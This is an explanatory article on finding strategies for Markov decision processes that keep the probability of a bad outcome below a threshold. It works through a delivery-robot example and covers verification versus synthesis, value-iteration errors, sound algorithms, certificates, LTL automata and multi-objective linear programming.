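# Finding strategies that meet a probability threshold on a safety requirement in stochastic planning

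## What does it mean to find a strategy that meets a probability threshold?

Probabilistic model checking is a set of methods for analysing systems whose behaviour is partly random. An engineer describes the system in a mathematical model and writes a requirement in a formal language. A program, the model checker, then calculates how likely the system is to meet the requirement. Many of these models also contain decisions, and the same methods can produce a rule for making them.

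Safety requirements in stochastic planning often limit the probability of a bad outcome to at most some threshold, λ. Finding a strategy that meets the threshold means finding a rule for choosing actions that keeps this probability at or below λ. The result comes with a mathematical guarantee, but Kwiatkowska and Parker point out in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* that the guarantee holds only for the model and the requirement as specified.

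### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, write an MDP as a tuple (S, s̄, A, δ, AP, L). S is a finite set of states, s̄ is the initial state and A is the set of actions. Each state offers one or more actions. Taking action a in state s leads to a random next state, with known probabilities δ(s, a) that depend only on s and a. L(s) is the set of labels from a list AP, such as "crash", that are true in s. The choice of action has no probability attached to it, which distinguishes it from a chance event.

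For example, a delivery robot leaves its depot and sees a light, which is A or B with probability 1/2 each. The light does not affect the danger ahead. Either way, the robot reaches the same junction, where it makes the only real choice in the model. If it takes the short route, it arrives on time with probability 0.8 and crashes with probability 0.2. If it takes the long route, it never crashes, but it arrives on time with probability 0.4 and late with probability 0.6. The threshold on the probability of crashing is λ = 0.1.

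| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| depot | leave | light A 1/2, light B 1/2 |
| light A | drive on | junction 1 |
| light B | drive on | junction 1 |
| junction | short | on time 0.8, crash 0.2 |
| junction | long | on time 0.4, late 0.6 |
| on time, late, crash | stay | same state 1 |

The crash state is the bad state, which the safety requirement allows only with small probability. The "stay" actions in the last row are a convention. Every state must offer some action, so a run that is over repeats its final state forever.

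### From a strategy to a risk

A strategy is a rule that picks the next action based on what has happened so far. Formally, it is a function σ that takes a finite path (the record of states and actions up to now) and returns a probability distribution over the actions available in the path's last state. The literature on learning calls this a policy. Papers on verification also use "scheduler" and "adversary".

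Once the strategy is fixed, the model has no choices left and becomes a Markov chain, which consists only of states and probabilities. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues build this chain using whole histories as its states. Histories are necessary because a strategy may act differently in the same state depending on what happened earlier. From a history ρ that ends in state s, the chain moves to "ρ, then action a, then state t" with probability σ(ρ)(a) · δ(s, a)(t), which is the probability that the strategy σ picks a after ρ, times the probability that a leads from s to t.

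The probability of reaching a bad state is now an ordinary calculation. Take every finite path that ends in a bad state for the first time, multiply the probabilities along it, and add up the results. Suppose the robot always takes the short route. It has two ways to crash, one past each light:

- depot, light A, junction, crash: 1/2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1
- depot, light B, junction, crash: 1/2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1

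The total risk is 0.2. In a model with loops, the sum can have infinitely many terms, so a model checker solves equations instead of listing paths.

The minimum and maximum risk of a state are the lowest and highest probabilities, over all strategies, of reaching a bad state from there. We can find these values for the robot without an algorithm. A crash can happen only on the short route, so a strategy that takes that route with overall probability q has risk 0.2 × q, whether it chooses by coin toss or by looking back at the light. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the minimum risk at the depot is 0 and the maximum is 0.2.

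### Writing the requirement as a formula

Model checkers need the requirement in a precise language. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for requirements on a single run. The formula

G ¬crash

means "never crash": G stands for "always" and ¬ for "not". It is either true or false of any one run of the robot, and it involves no probability at all. LTL can also express order and repetition, such as visiting one place before another or returning to a charging point again and again.

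Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts the probability bound into the formula. The robot's requirement becomes

P≤0.1 [F crash]

where F stands for "eventually". In words, the probability that a run ever reaches a crash is at most 0.1. A run either crashes at some point or never does, so it would come to the same thing to require "never crash" with probability at least 0.9. There is no deadline in the formula: a crash counts whether it comes after four steps or four thousand. Designers who care only about a certain period can add a step limit to F.

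A PCTL formula of this kind is true or false of a state, whereas an LTL formula is true or false of a run. The PCTL formula can therefore appear inside another probability bound, as a label can, but such nesting makes finding a strategy much harder.

### Every strategy, or some strategy?

The probability of a crash depends on the strategy, but the formula P≤0.1 [F crash] does not by itself specify which strategies the bound applies to. The two possible answers lead to different problems.

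In verification, the bound must hold under every strategy of the MDP. In synthesis, it is enough that it holds under some strategy, and the task is to return one. For an upper bound on risk, the two problems reduce to two comparisons:

- Verification succeeds exactly when the maximum risk is at most λ.
- Synthesis succeeds exactly when the minimum risk is at most λ, and a strategy with the minimum risk is then a valid answer.

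For the robot, verification fails because the maximum risk, 0.2, is above the threshold of 0.1. The strategy "always short" is a counterexample. Synthesis succeeds because the minimum risk is 0, which "always long" achieves. The risk is 0.2 × q, so any strategy that takes the short route on at most half of all deliveries also stays within the threshold.

This distinction matters in practice because the usual notation doesn't show it. *The P operator*, a page in the manual for the model checker PRISM, explains that a bound on an MDP applies to all strategies. A user who checked the robot against P<=0.1 [F crash] would get the answer "false" and might conclude that the job cannot be done safely. To find out whether some strategy meets the bound, the user can instead query Pmin=? [F crash], which returns the minimum probability of a crash. PRISM can also output a strategy that attains this minimum.

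Whether the bound must hold under every strategy or only one depends on what the choices in the model represent. Forejt and colleagues write that an unresolved choice can represent the order in which parallel processes take their steps, the behaviour of an unknown environment, or a detail that the designer has left open. The designer controls none of these, so a guarantee has to hold under every strategy, including foolish ones. This is why strategies are also called "schedulers" and "adversaries". In planning, the agent makes the choices, so one good strategy is enough.

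The same mathematics applies whoever makes the choices. Kwiatkowska and Parker mention work on hardware security modules in which researchers modelled the attacker's options as the choices, so synthesising the best strategy produced a method for guessing PINs. Verification and synthesis can also share algorithms. If it is false that every strategy has a risk above λ, then some strategy has a risk of λ or less, so synthesis for one bound succeeds when verification of the opposite bound fails. Kwiatkowska (2014) called this reuse "not a well known fact" in the lecture slides *Probabilistic model checking with PRISM*.

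### Where the approach came from

MDPs are older than model checking. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, trace them to Richard Bellman, who in 1957 considered a machine that can break down or produce defective items. Its owner has to decide when to inspect it, repair it or leave it alone. Work in that tradition aimed to optimise a quantity, usually a cost.

Verification researchers came to the same model in the 1980s while trying to prove that randomised algorithms were correct. This was hard to do by hand, especially when several processes ran at once. They already had temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli had introduced for specifying programs. According to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), a concurrent program counted as correct only if it met its specification with probability one, even under the worst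 possible scheduler. Their paper settled the computational complexity of checking this for requirements in LTL.

The logic PCTL introduced specifications with probability bounds other than one. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a survey of applications by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), credits it to Hansson and Jonsson (1994) for Markov chains and to Bianco and de Alfaro (1995) for MDPs. It was developed partly because engineers wanted to check the performance and reliability of systems such as computer networks, where whether something happens "with probability one" is rarely the interesting question.

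The model checker PRISM had its first official public release in 2001, according to its developers Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker in *Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM* (2016). Storm, a newer model checker that researchers often use from Python, is about a decade old. The 2025 survey describes a clear shift in recent years from checking finished systems to synthesising controllers, most visibly in robotics. In one project it covers, mobile robots in offices and care homes ran model checking repeatedly inside their own control software as the map of the building changed.

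### Why accept any risk at all?

In many systems, no strategy can meet a threshold of zero, even though it would be simpler to state and easier to defend. The Storm tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models a children's dice game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The players' only decision is which fruit to take when the die shows a basket. The model has about 22,500 states, and the best strategy wins with probability 0.6314. If the raven's arrival is the bad state, the minimum risk is 1 − 0.6314 = 0.3686, so a strategy can meet a threshold of 0.4 but not one of 0.3. Physical systems usually have a minimum risk above zero too, though a much smaller one, because sensors and components fail whatever the controller does. Technical standards for safety-critical systems allow for this by defining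 safety integrity levels, which specify tolerable probabilities or rates of failure. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the example of a requirement that an airbag fail to deploy within 0.02 seconds with probability at most one in a million.

In other systems, including the robot, zero risk is attainable but reduces performance. With λ = 0, the robot must always take the long route, and it arrives on time for only 40% of deliveries. If the long route also had a small chance of a crash, there would be no permissible way to leave the junction, and the robot could meet the requirement only by not setting out.

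How much a zero threshold reduces performance depends on whether the agent can try again. In a small model from Forejt and colleagues, a system can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns it to the start, or by a risky one, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails outright. If it uses only the safe procedure, it never fails and still finishes the task with probability one, after 3⅓ attempts on average. Avoiding all risk therefore delays this system, but it makes the robot miss deadlines because the robot has only one attempt per delivery.

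When a requirement has a probability threshold, whether it is met can depend on the exact transition probabilities in the model. Baier and colleagues note that questions about probability one in an MDP depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If the short route's crash probability were 0.05 instead of 0.2, it would still be false that every strategy avoids a crash with certainty. But the maximum risk would fall to 0.05, and verification against λ = 0.1 would succeed. An error in estimating the crash probability could therefore make verification succeed when it should fail.

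### Deterministic or randomised, memoryless or with memory

Strategies differ in whether they use chance and in how much of the past they depend on. A deterministic strategy picks one action for each history, while a randomised strategy may choose among several actions with given probabilities. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, so it uses the same action, or the same probabilities, every time the agent is in that state. A finite-memory strategy also keeps a bounded record of the past.

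Forejt and colleagues make "bounded record" precise with a finite set of modes. The strategy starts in one mode, a fixed rule updates the mode after each step, and the choice of action depends on both the mode and the current state. A memoryless strategy is the special case with a single mode. Strategies that need an unlimited record, such as an unbounded count of steps, have infinite memory.

The robot has room for all four combinations:

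| | Memoryless | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always take the long route. | Take the short route after light A and the long route after light B. |
| Randomised | At the junction, toss a fair coin between the two routes. | After light A, toss a fair coin between the routes; after light B, take the long route. |

Two modes are enough for the strategies in the right-hand column. The robot starts in mode A, switches to mode B if it sees light B, and uses its mode to decide what to do at the junction. It needs the modes because the junction is the same state after either light. If the model had a separate junction state for each light, "short after A, long after B" would be a memoryless strategy.

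## How does a model checker compute the lowest achievable risk?

When the agent's only goal is to meet one threshold, the model checker just has to compute the minimum risk at the initial state and compare it with λ.

Model checkers compute the minimum risk for all states together, then derive a strategy from the result. In principle, a program could instead try strategies one at a time. Forejt and colleagues use the fact that some deterministic memoryless strategy always attains the minimum, so choosing actions at random or remembering the past cannot lower the risk further. That leaves finitely many strategies to try, but a model with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰.

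### The Bellman equation for risk

Write x(s) for the minimum risk of state s. In a bad state, x(s) = 1. In any other state, the agent picks an action, lands in a random next state t and continues from there as safely as it can. Therefore

x(s) = min over actions a of Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) · x(t)

This is the Bellman equation for minimum risk. At the robot's junction, the two actions give

- short: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
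- long: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0 = 0

so the minimum risk is 0, and the same value carries back through both lights to the depot. To obtain a strategy, the model checker takes an action in each state that attains the minimum. At the junction that is the long route.

The equation can have several solutions. In the state "late", the only action leads back to "late", so the equation there is x(late) = x(late), which any number solves. Setting x to 1 in every state of the robot model satisfies all the equations, although it would mean that a crash is certain. The true minimum risks are the smallest solution, known as the least fixed point of the Bellman operator B. This operator turns a list of values x into the right-hand side of the equation.

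### Settling the easy states first

A model checker can rule out the false solutions by first finding the states whose minimum risk is 0. Forejt and colleagues give a procedure that looks only at which transitions are possible and ignores their probabilities:

1. Start with a set R that contains the bad states.
2. Add every state in which each available action has some chance of leading into R.
3. Repeat step 2 until R stops growing.

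A state that remains outside R has an action that leads only to other states outside R, so the agent can avoid the bad states forever by always choosing such an action. For the robot, R starts as {crash}. The junction is not added, because the long route cannot lead to a crash, so R never grows and the other six states have minimum risk 0. A similar search finds the states with minimum risk 1, from which every strategy eventually reaches a bad state. Once the states with minimum risk 0 are assigned that value, the Bellman equation for minimum risk has exactly one solution.

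Maximum probabilities need more work because of end components. An end component is a set of states and actions within which a strategy can stay for ever, moving between any two of its states. When the agent is minimising risk, it can stay safely in an end component without bad states, so the search above has already given those states the value 0. But suppose that the junction had a third action, "wait", that left the robot where it was. The equation for the maximum risk there would be x = max(0.2, 0, x), which every number from 0.2 to 1 solves. The true value is 0.2, which a search for states with value 0 or 1 cannot find. Model checkers often remove this ambiguity by collapsing the end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out.

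Choosing an action with the highest value in each state does not always give a strategy that achieves the maximum probability. At the junction, "wait" and "short" both have the value 0.2, but a robot that always waits never crashes, so its crash probability is 0. Forejt and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the recorded action only when a new one is strictly better. Maximum probabilities also matter for synthesis because some temporal requirements reduce to reaching a good set of states with the highest possible probability.

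### Linear programming and policy iteration

The minimum risks are also the solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear:

maximise Σₛ x(s), subject to

- x(s) = 1 for states with minimum risk 1, and x(s) = 0 for states with minimum risk 0
- x(s) ≤ Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) · x(t) for every other state s and every action a in it

The constraints keep x(s) at or below the value of every action, and the maximisation raises x(s) until it equals the lowest of these values. The zeros are essential here too, because if the program left x(late) free, its only constraint would be x(late) ≤ x(late), and the maximisation could raise it without limit. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so checking whether the minimum risk is at most λ takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. The next section explains a different linear program that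 handles several requirements at once.

Policy iteration works directly on strategies, starting with any deterministic memoryless one. It computes the strategy's risk in every state by solving the linear equations of a Markov chain, then switches to a better action wherever one exists. It repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process ends because there are finitely many such strategies and each round improves on the last.

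Both methods give exact answers in theory, but model size limits linear programming in practice. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that linear programming often falls behind other approaches once a model has a few thousand states.

### Why ordinary value iteration can accept a threshold wrongly

Most tools use value iteration by default. It starts with the value 1 in the bad states and 0 everywhere else, then applies the Bellman operator repeatedly. After n rounds, the value of a state is the minimum probability of reaching a bad state within n steps. These values rise towards the true minimum risk but generally never reach it, so the program usually stops when no value changes by more than some small ε in a round.

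That rule measures how fast the values are moving, which can be very different from how far they still have to go. Consider a state with one action, which leads to a crash with probability 0.01, to a safe finish with probability 0.01, and otherwise back to the same state. Crashing and finishing are equally likely, so the true risk is 0.5. Value iteration computes xₙ = 0.01 + 0.98 · xₙ₋₁, starting from x₀ = 0:

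| Round | Value | Change in this round | Distance to the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.4900 |
| 2 | 0.0198 | 0.0098 | 0.4802 |
| 50 | 0.3179 | 0.0037 | 0.1821 |
| 115 | 0.4510 | just under 0.0010 | 0.0490 |

With ε = 0.001, the program stops after round 115 and reports a risk of about 0.45, but the true risk is 0.5. A user with a threshold of 0.47 would wrongly conclude that the system is safe enough. The remaining error is always 49 times the last change.

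Value iteration can also select the wrong strategy. Suppose the state had a second action with an immediate crash probability of 0.47, and λ = 0.48. The second action meets the threshold, but value iteration would stop at 0.451 and select the slow action, whose risk is 0.5.

A smaller ε helps in this example. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) gives 10⁻⁶ as the default in most probabilistic model checkers, which would reduce the error to less than 0.00005. But the paper also notes that ε has, in general, no formal relation to the final error. If the probabilities of crashing and finishing were each 10⁻⁷, the first round would change the value by less than 10⁻⁶, so the program would stop there and report a risk of 10⁻⁷, although the true risk would still be 0.5. Stopping on the relative change instead would give about 0.083.

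Real tools have made errors of this kind. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports that PRISM and Storm, run with ε = 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248 for a small MDP in which the maximum probability of reaching a target is 0.75.

Underestimating the minimum risk is dangerous because it can make an unachievable threshold look achievable. A lower bound above the threshold λ proves that no strategy meets it, but a lower bound below λ doesn't prove that one does. That requires an upper bound no greater than λ.

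### Three ways to get an upper bound

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice in parallel. One run starts from 0 as before. The other starts from 1 in every state that the graph search has not settled, and its values fall towards the true risk. In the example, the two runs give 0.451 and 0.549 after 115 rounds. A threshold of 0.47 lies between them, so the program continues. After 140 rounds the lower value passes 0.47, and the program can conclude that no strategy meets the threshold. The two values come within 0.001 of each other after 342 rounds.

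The upper run works only if the equation has a single solution. If the junction had a "wait" action and the program were computing the maximum risk, the upper value would stay at 1 forever. Tools avoid this by collapsing end components first. Interval iteration can also be slow. On the MDP that produced 0.7248, Quatmann and Katoen needed roughly 300,000 iterations in both PRISM and Storm to get a correct answer.

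Their own method, sound value iteration, extracts an upper bound from a lower run and some extra bookkeeping. It is easiest to see in a Markov chain. For each undecided state s, the program computes two numbers:

- a(s), the probability of reaching a bad state within k steps
- b(s), the probability of still being in an undecided state after k steps

Let u be the highest risk of any undecided state. In the state with this risk, u ≤ a + b · u, because a run that is still undecided after k steps has a further risk of at most u. Rearranging gives u ≤ a / (1 − b). The state with the highest risk is unknown, so the program takes the largest value of a / (1 − b) over all undecided states as a safe upper bound, and the smallest as a safe lower bound.

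For the slow state, one round gives a = 0.01 and b = 0.98, so the ratio a / (1 − b) is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. Both bounds are already exact because there is only one undecided state. Larger models have many undecided states with different ratios, so the advantage is smaller. Quatmann and Katoen extended the method to MDPs and measured an average speed-up of about 20% on their benchmarks.

Ordinary value iteration usually gets close to the right answer but doesn't prove that it has. Optimistic value iteration, introduced by Hartmanns and Kaminski, tries to supply the proof. The program runs ordinary value iteration until it would normally stop, then adds a small margin to every value to get a guess at an upper bound. It then applies the Bellman operator to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. If they all rise, the program discards the guess and returns to value iteration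 with a smaller stopping threshold ε.

In the example, adding 0.001 to 0.451 gives a guess of 0.452. The operator turns this into 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.452 = 0.453, which is higher, so the guess fails. Only a guess of 0.5 or more can pass. Hartmanns and Kaminski cannot guarantee that their method terminates, but it terminated on every model they tested. It usually took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration.

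### Certificates that another program can check

The test in optimistic value iteration is also useful outside that algorithm. A list of values u is an inductive upper bound if B(u) ≤ u in every state, meaning that applying the Bellman operator B once raises no value. Any such u is at or above the true minimum risk in every state. This is because value iteration from 0 starts at or below u, and B preserves order, so every later round also stays at or below u. The rounds converge to the true minimum risk, so it cannot exceed u.

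An inductive upper bound u also provides a strategy, which takes in each state the action that attains the minimum in B(u). The same argument, applied to the Markov chain of this strategy, shows that its risk is at most u. If u is at most λ in the initial state, it therefore provides both a strategy and a proof that the strategy meets the threshold. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses such bounds to build shields for learning agents.

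Checking a bound is much easier than finding one. A checker tests the claim that the slow state has a risk of at most 0.47 by computing 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.47 = 0.4706. This is more than 0.47, so the calculation does not support the claim. A bound of 0.5 passes, since 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.5.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) develops this idea into certificates for both upper and lower bounds. Lower bounds are harder because reversing the inequality to x ≤ B(x) is not enough: the false solution with 1 in every state also satisfies it. The certificate for a lower bound on minimum risk therefore includes a second list of numbers, which bounds each state's distance to the bad states. These numbers show that no strategy can avoid the bad states with certainty from any state where the certificate gives a positive lower bound.

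They proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that valid certificates imply correct bounds, and generated a checker from the verified code. The checker uses exact fractions, whereas model checkers usually round each result to the nearest number the machine can store. A tiny rounding error can make B(u) slightly larger than u, which makes the certificate invalid. Standard interval iteration produced many invalid certificates for this reason. They reduced the problem by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down, and by mixing each new value with a share of the old one.

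With these changes, or with exact policy iteration, Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. It usually generated certificates in less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually ran out of time on models with more than 10 million. The checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. The proofs do not cover the step in which the tool builds the MDP from an engineer's model description, or the code that writes the MDP and the certificate to files and reads them back in.

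### Which algorithm works best in practice?

Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, compared the methods in two model checkers, Storm and mcsta. These are some of their results on 80 benchmark instances with a limit of 15 minutes each:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration (Storm) | 74 | 5 | 1 |
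| Ordinary value iteration (mcsta) | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi (Storm) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming with COPT (mcsta) | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| Exact linear programming with SoPlex (Storm) | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Ordinary value iteration was the fastest method and gave the most wrong answers in this table. In Storm, interval iteration and optimistic value iteration each solved 77 instances, and none of the three sound variants gave a wrong answer. No variant was fastest on every model. The study recommends value iteration, particularly its optimistic variant, as a default.

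The results for mcsta were less reassuring, with 2 wrong answers from its version of optimistic iteration, 13 from sound iteration and 12 from interval iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute this at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components. A method with a correctness proof can still have a faulty implementation, which is a good argument for separate certificates. Chatterjee and colleagues found bugs in their own additions to Storm by checking the certificates it produced.

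Linear programming and policy iteration can also give wrong answers when they use rounded arithmetic. Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of MDPs in which progress towards either end of a chain is very slow. With 41 states, the true minimum probability of reaching one end is 1/3, but ordinary value iteration returned 0.247. If that end were the bad state, a user would wrongly accept a threshold of 0.3. On slightly larger members of the family, policy iteration and several linear programming solvers returned about 1/2, so a user would reject a threshold of 0.4 even though some strategy meets it. Policy iteration fails when small errors in evaluating one strategy prevent it from detecting that another is better.

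Realistic models have far more than 41 states because each added feature multiplies the number of states. A robot on a 100 × 100 grid with ten battery levels has 100,000. In 2011, Forejt and colleagues reported results for models of network protocols and distributed algorithms with 166,016 to 1,870,338 states. Running time can depend more on how quickly the values converge than on the number of states. The smallest model, a consensus protocol, was the slowest, taking 70,681 rounds of value iteration and about six minutes for one property. A network model with 1.46 million states needed 59 rounds and a quarter of a second.

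### From bad states to temporal requirements

So far the requirement has been to avoid certain states. Many other requirements depend on the order of events, so the current state alone isn't enough to tell whether a run has broken them. The standard solution is to translate the formula for the requirement into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels of each state the run visits and keeps track of the history relevant to the requirement.

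Suppose that light A tells the robot that its delivery is urgent. It must never crash, and after light A it must also never be late. In LTL, this is

G ¬crash ∧ G (lightA → G ¬late)

It is a safety formula, which means that any run that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps. Three automaton states are enough:

| Automaton state | On reading light A | On reading late | On reading crash |
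|---|---|---|---|
| relaxed | urgent | relaxed | violated |
| urgent | urgent | violated | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

All other labels leave the automaton where it is. It starts in "relaxed".

The model checker now combines the MDP and the automaton into a product, a larger MDP whose states are pairs (s, q) of a robot state and an automaton state. If action a leads from s to t with some probability, it leads from (s, q) to (t, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the automaton's next state after reading the labels of t. The full product has 7 × 3 = 21 states, but the robot can reach only ten of them, including two copies of the junction, one for each light.

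A run breaks the formula exactly when it reaches a product state containing "violated". These are the new bad states, and the Bellman equation applies as before:

| Product state | Risk of short | Risk of long | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (junction, urgent) | 0.2, by crashing | 0.6, by being late | 0.2 |
| (junction, relaxed) | 0.2, by crashing | 0 | 0 |

At the depot, each light has probability 1/2, so the minimum risk of breaking the formula is 1/2 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.1, which equals the threshold λ = 0.1. The synthesis therefore succeeds.

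The best strategy in the product is memoryless. It takes the short route in (junction, urgent) and the long route in (junction, relaxed). The real robot has only one junction state, so it has to run the automaton alongside its controller and use the automaton's state as memory when it chooses a route. This gives the rule "short after light A, long after light B" from the first section, with "urgent" and "relaxed" as its two modes. Without this memory, the robot could not meet the threshold, because always taking the short route violates the formula with probability 0.2, always taking the long route violates it with probability 0.3, and tossing a coin at the junction gives a probability in between.

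### Requirements about what happens for ever

Some LTL formulas are not safety formulas. For example, no finite part of a run can violate "return to the charging point again and again", because the robot could still return no matter how long it has stayed away. For these formulas, the model checker needs an automaton that accepts or rejects infinite runs. Forejt and colleagues use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs (L, K) of sets of automaton states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often.

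A model checker uses end components to check this condition. Under any strategy, a run of a finite MDP eventually settles in an end component with probability one. An end component of the product is accepting if, for some pair, it contains a state from K and none from L. Once inside an accepting end component, the agent can keep visiting every state in the component forever and so satisfy the formula with probability one. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula therefore equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component.

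Forejt and colleagues give an example using their task system, which can reset after a failed attempt. The formula requires the system to take the risky procedure at least once and eventually remain finished forever. One of the product's three end components is accepting, and the system can reach it with probability one because it can reset after every failure and try the risky procedure again.

If the probability of breaking such a formula may be at most λ, the model checker tests whether the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component is at least 1 − λ. Here a lower bound is enough to accept the threshold. If value iteration stops early, the checker may therefore reject a threshold that some strategy meets, but apart from rounding errors it won't accept one that no strategy meets.

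### How much the formula adds to the cost

Building the product, finding its end components and computing the probabilities all take time polynomial in the sizes of the MDP and the automaton. The main obstacle is the size of the automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The usual translation of LTL first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label and can be exponentially larger than the formula. Making that automaton deterministic can add a second exponential.

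The second step is hard to avoid because a nondeterministic automaton accepts a run if some sequence of guesses succeeds, and a good guess may depend on later events. In an MDP, those events are random and the agent cannot foresee them. A deterministic automaton is in exactly one state after each history, so the product preserves the probabilities of the original model.

Double exponentials grow very quickly, from 65,536 for 2 to the power 2⁴ to about 4.3 billion for 2 to the power 2⁵. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that the problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. Simple formulas such as P≤0.1 [F crash] do avoid it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that these formulas need no automaton and can be checked in time linear in the size of the formula and polynomial in the size of the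 MDP.

The worst case is rarely a problem in practice because engineers tend to write short formulas and the automaton is usually much smaller than the MDP. But even a ten-state automaton can turn a model with a million states into a product with ten million. At about that size, Chatterjee and colleagues could usually no longer generate a certificate within their 15-minute limit.

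## What if the agent must be safe and also achieve a goal?

Designers seldom want the strategy with the lowest risk, because the Bellman equation for minimum risk does not include the agent's task. For the delivery robot, it gives "always long", which has an on-time probability of 0.4. If the depot had a "stay" action, never setting out would be just as safe, and a model checker could return that strategy instead. Maximising the on-time probability alone gives "always short", which raises that probability to 0.8, but its crash probability is twice the permitted limit of λ = 0.1.

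One possible compromise is to combine the two aims into a single score, with a penalty c for a crash. "Always short" then scores 0.8 − 0.2c and "always long" scores 0.4. If c is below 2, the short route scores higher, but it is too dangerous. If c is above 2, the long route scores higher, but it is needlessly cautious. At c = 2 every strategy scores 0.4, including those that break the threshold. No value of c therefore makes a strategy with exactly the permitted risk of 0.1 the only best one.

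The alternative is to keep the requirements separate and look for one strategy that satisfies them all. Finding a strategy for each requirement separately isn't enough. For example, "always long" keeps the crash probability below 0.1 and "always short" achieves an on-time probability of 0.8, but no strategy does both.

Parker (2015), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Controller Synthesis*, distinguishes three kinds of query about several objectives:

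- An achievability query asks whether some strategy satisfies all the bounds.
- A numerical query asks for the best value of one quantity, subject to bounds on the others.
- A Pareto query asks for all the best available trade-offs.

A PRISM user can write the robot's problem as the numerical query multi(Pmax=? [F ontime], P>=0.9 [G !crash]). A bound inside "multi" has to hold only for the strategy that PRISM is looking for, whereas a bound usually has to hold for every strategy.

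### Turning the safety bound around

The standard way to answer such queries is a linear program from *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008). Its input is an MDP with k sets of target states, F₁ to Fₖ, and k lower bounds, r₁ to rₖ. The task is to find a strategy that reaches each set Fᵢ with probability at least rᵢ. The target states must be absorbing, meaning a run that enters one stays there.

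A threshold on crashing is an upper bound, so the designer restates it as a lower bound: the robot must avoid a crash with probability at least 1 − λ. Every run of the robot ends in "on time", "late" or "crash", so it avoids a crash exactly when it reaches one of the first two. This gives two target sets:

- F₁ = {on time}, which the robot should reach with the highest possible probability
- F₂ = {on time, late}, which it must reach with probability at least 0.9

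The state "on time" belongs to both sets, which the method allows.

### The linear program, step by step

The linear program for minimum risk in the previous section had one variable per state, the risk from that state. Here the variables are expected counts. For each non-target state s and action a, y(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes a in s during a run. For each target state t, y(t) is the expected number of times a run enters t. A run can enter an absorbing target at most once, so y(t) is also the probability of reaching t.

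The constraints treat these numbers as a flow that starts at the initial state and drains into the targets:

1. For each non-target state s, the flow out equals the flow in: Σₐ y(s, a) = init(s) + Σₛ′,ₐ′ δ(s′, a′)(s) · y(s′, a′). Here init(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others.
2. For each target state t, y(t) is the flow into it: y(t) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ δ(s′, a′)(t) · y(s′, a′).
3. For each target set Fᵢ with a bound, the sum of y(t) over its states is at least rᵢ.
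4. No variable is negative.

A numerical query also has an objective, such as maximising the sum of y(t) over F₁. Once a solver has found a solution, the strategy follows by normalising, which means dividing each action's count by the total for its state:

σ(s)(a) = y(s, a) / Σ_b y(s, b)

For example, if the agent takes one of two actions in a state three times as often as the other, the strategy picks that action with probability 3/4.

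For the robot, the constraints are

- depot: y(leave) = 1
- each light: y(drive on) = 1/2
- junction: y(short) + y(long) = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1
- on time: y(on time) = 0.8 · y(short) + 0.4 · y(long)
- late: y(late) = 0.6 · y(long)
- safety: y(on time) + y(late) ≥ 0.9

Substituting y(long) = 1 − y(short) turns the safety constraint into 1 − 0.2 · y(short) ≥ 0.9, so y(short) is at most 1/2. The on-time probability, 0.4 + 0.4 · y(short), increases with y(short), so it is highest at y(short) = 1/2. The robot should therefore toss a fair coin at the junction. With this strategy, it arrives on time with probability 0.6, arrives late with probability 0.3 and crashes with probability 0.1.

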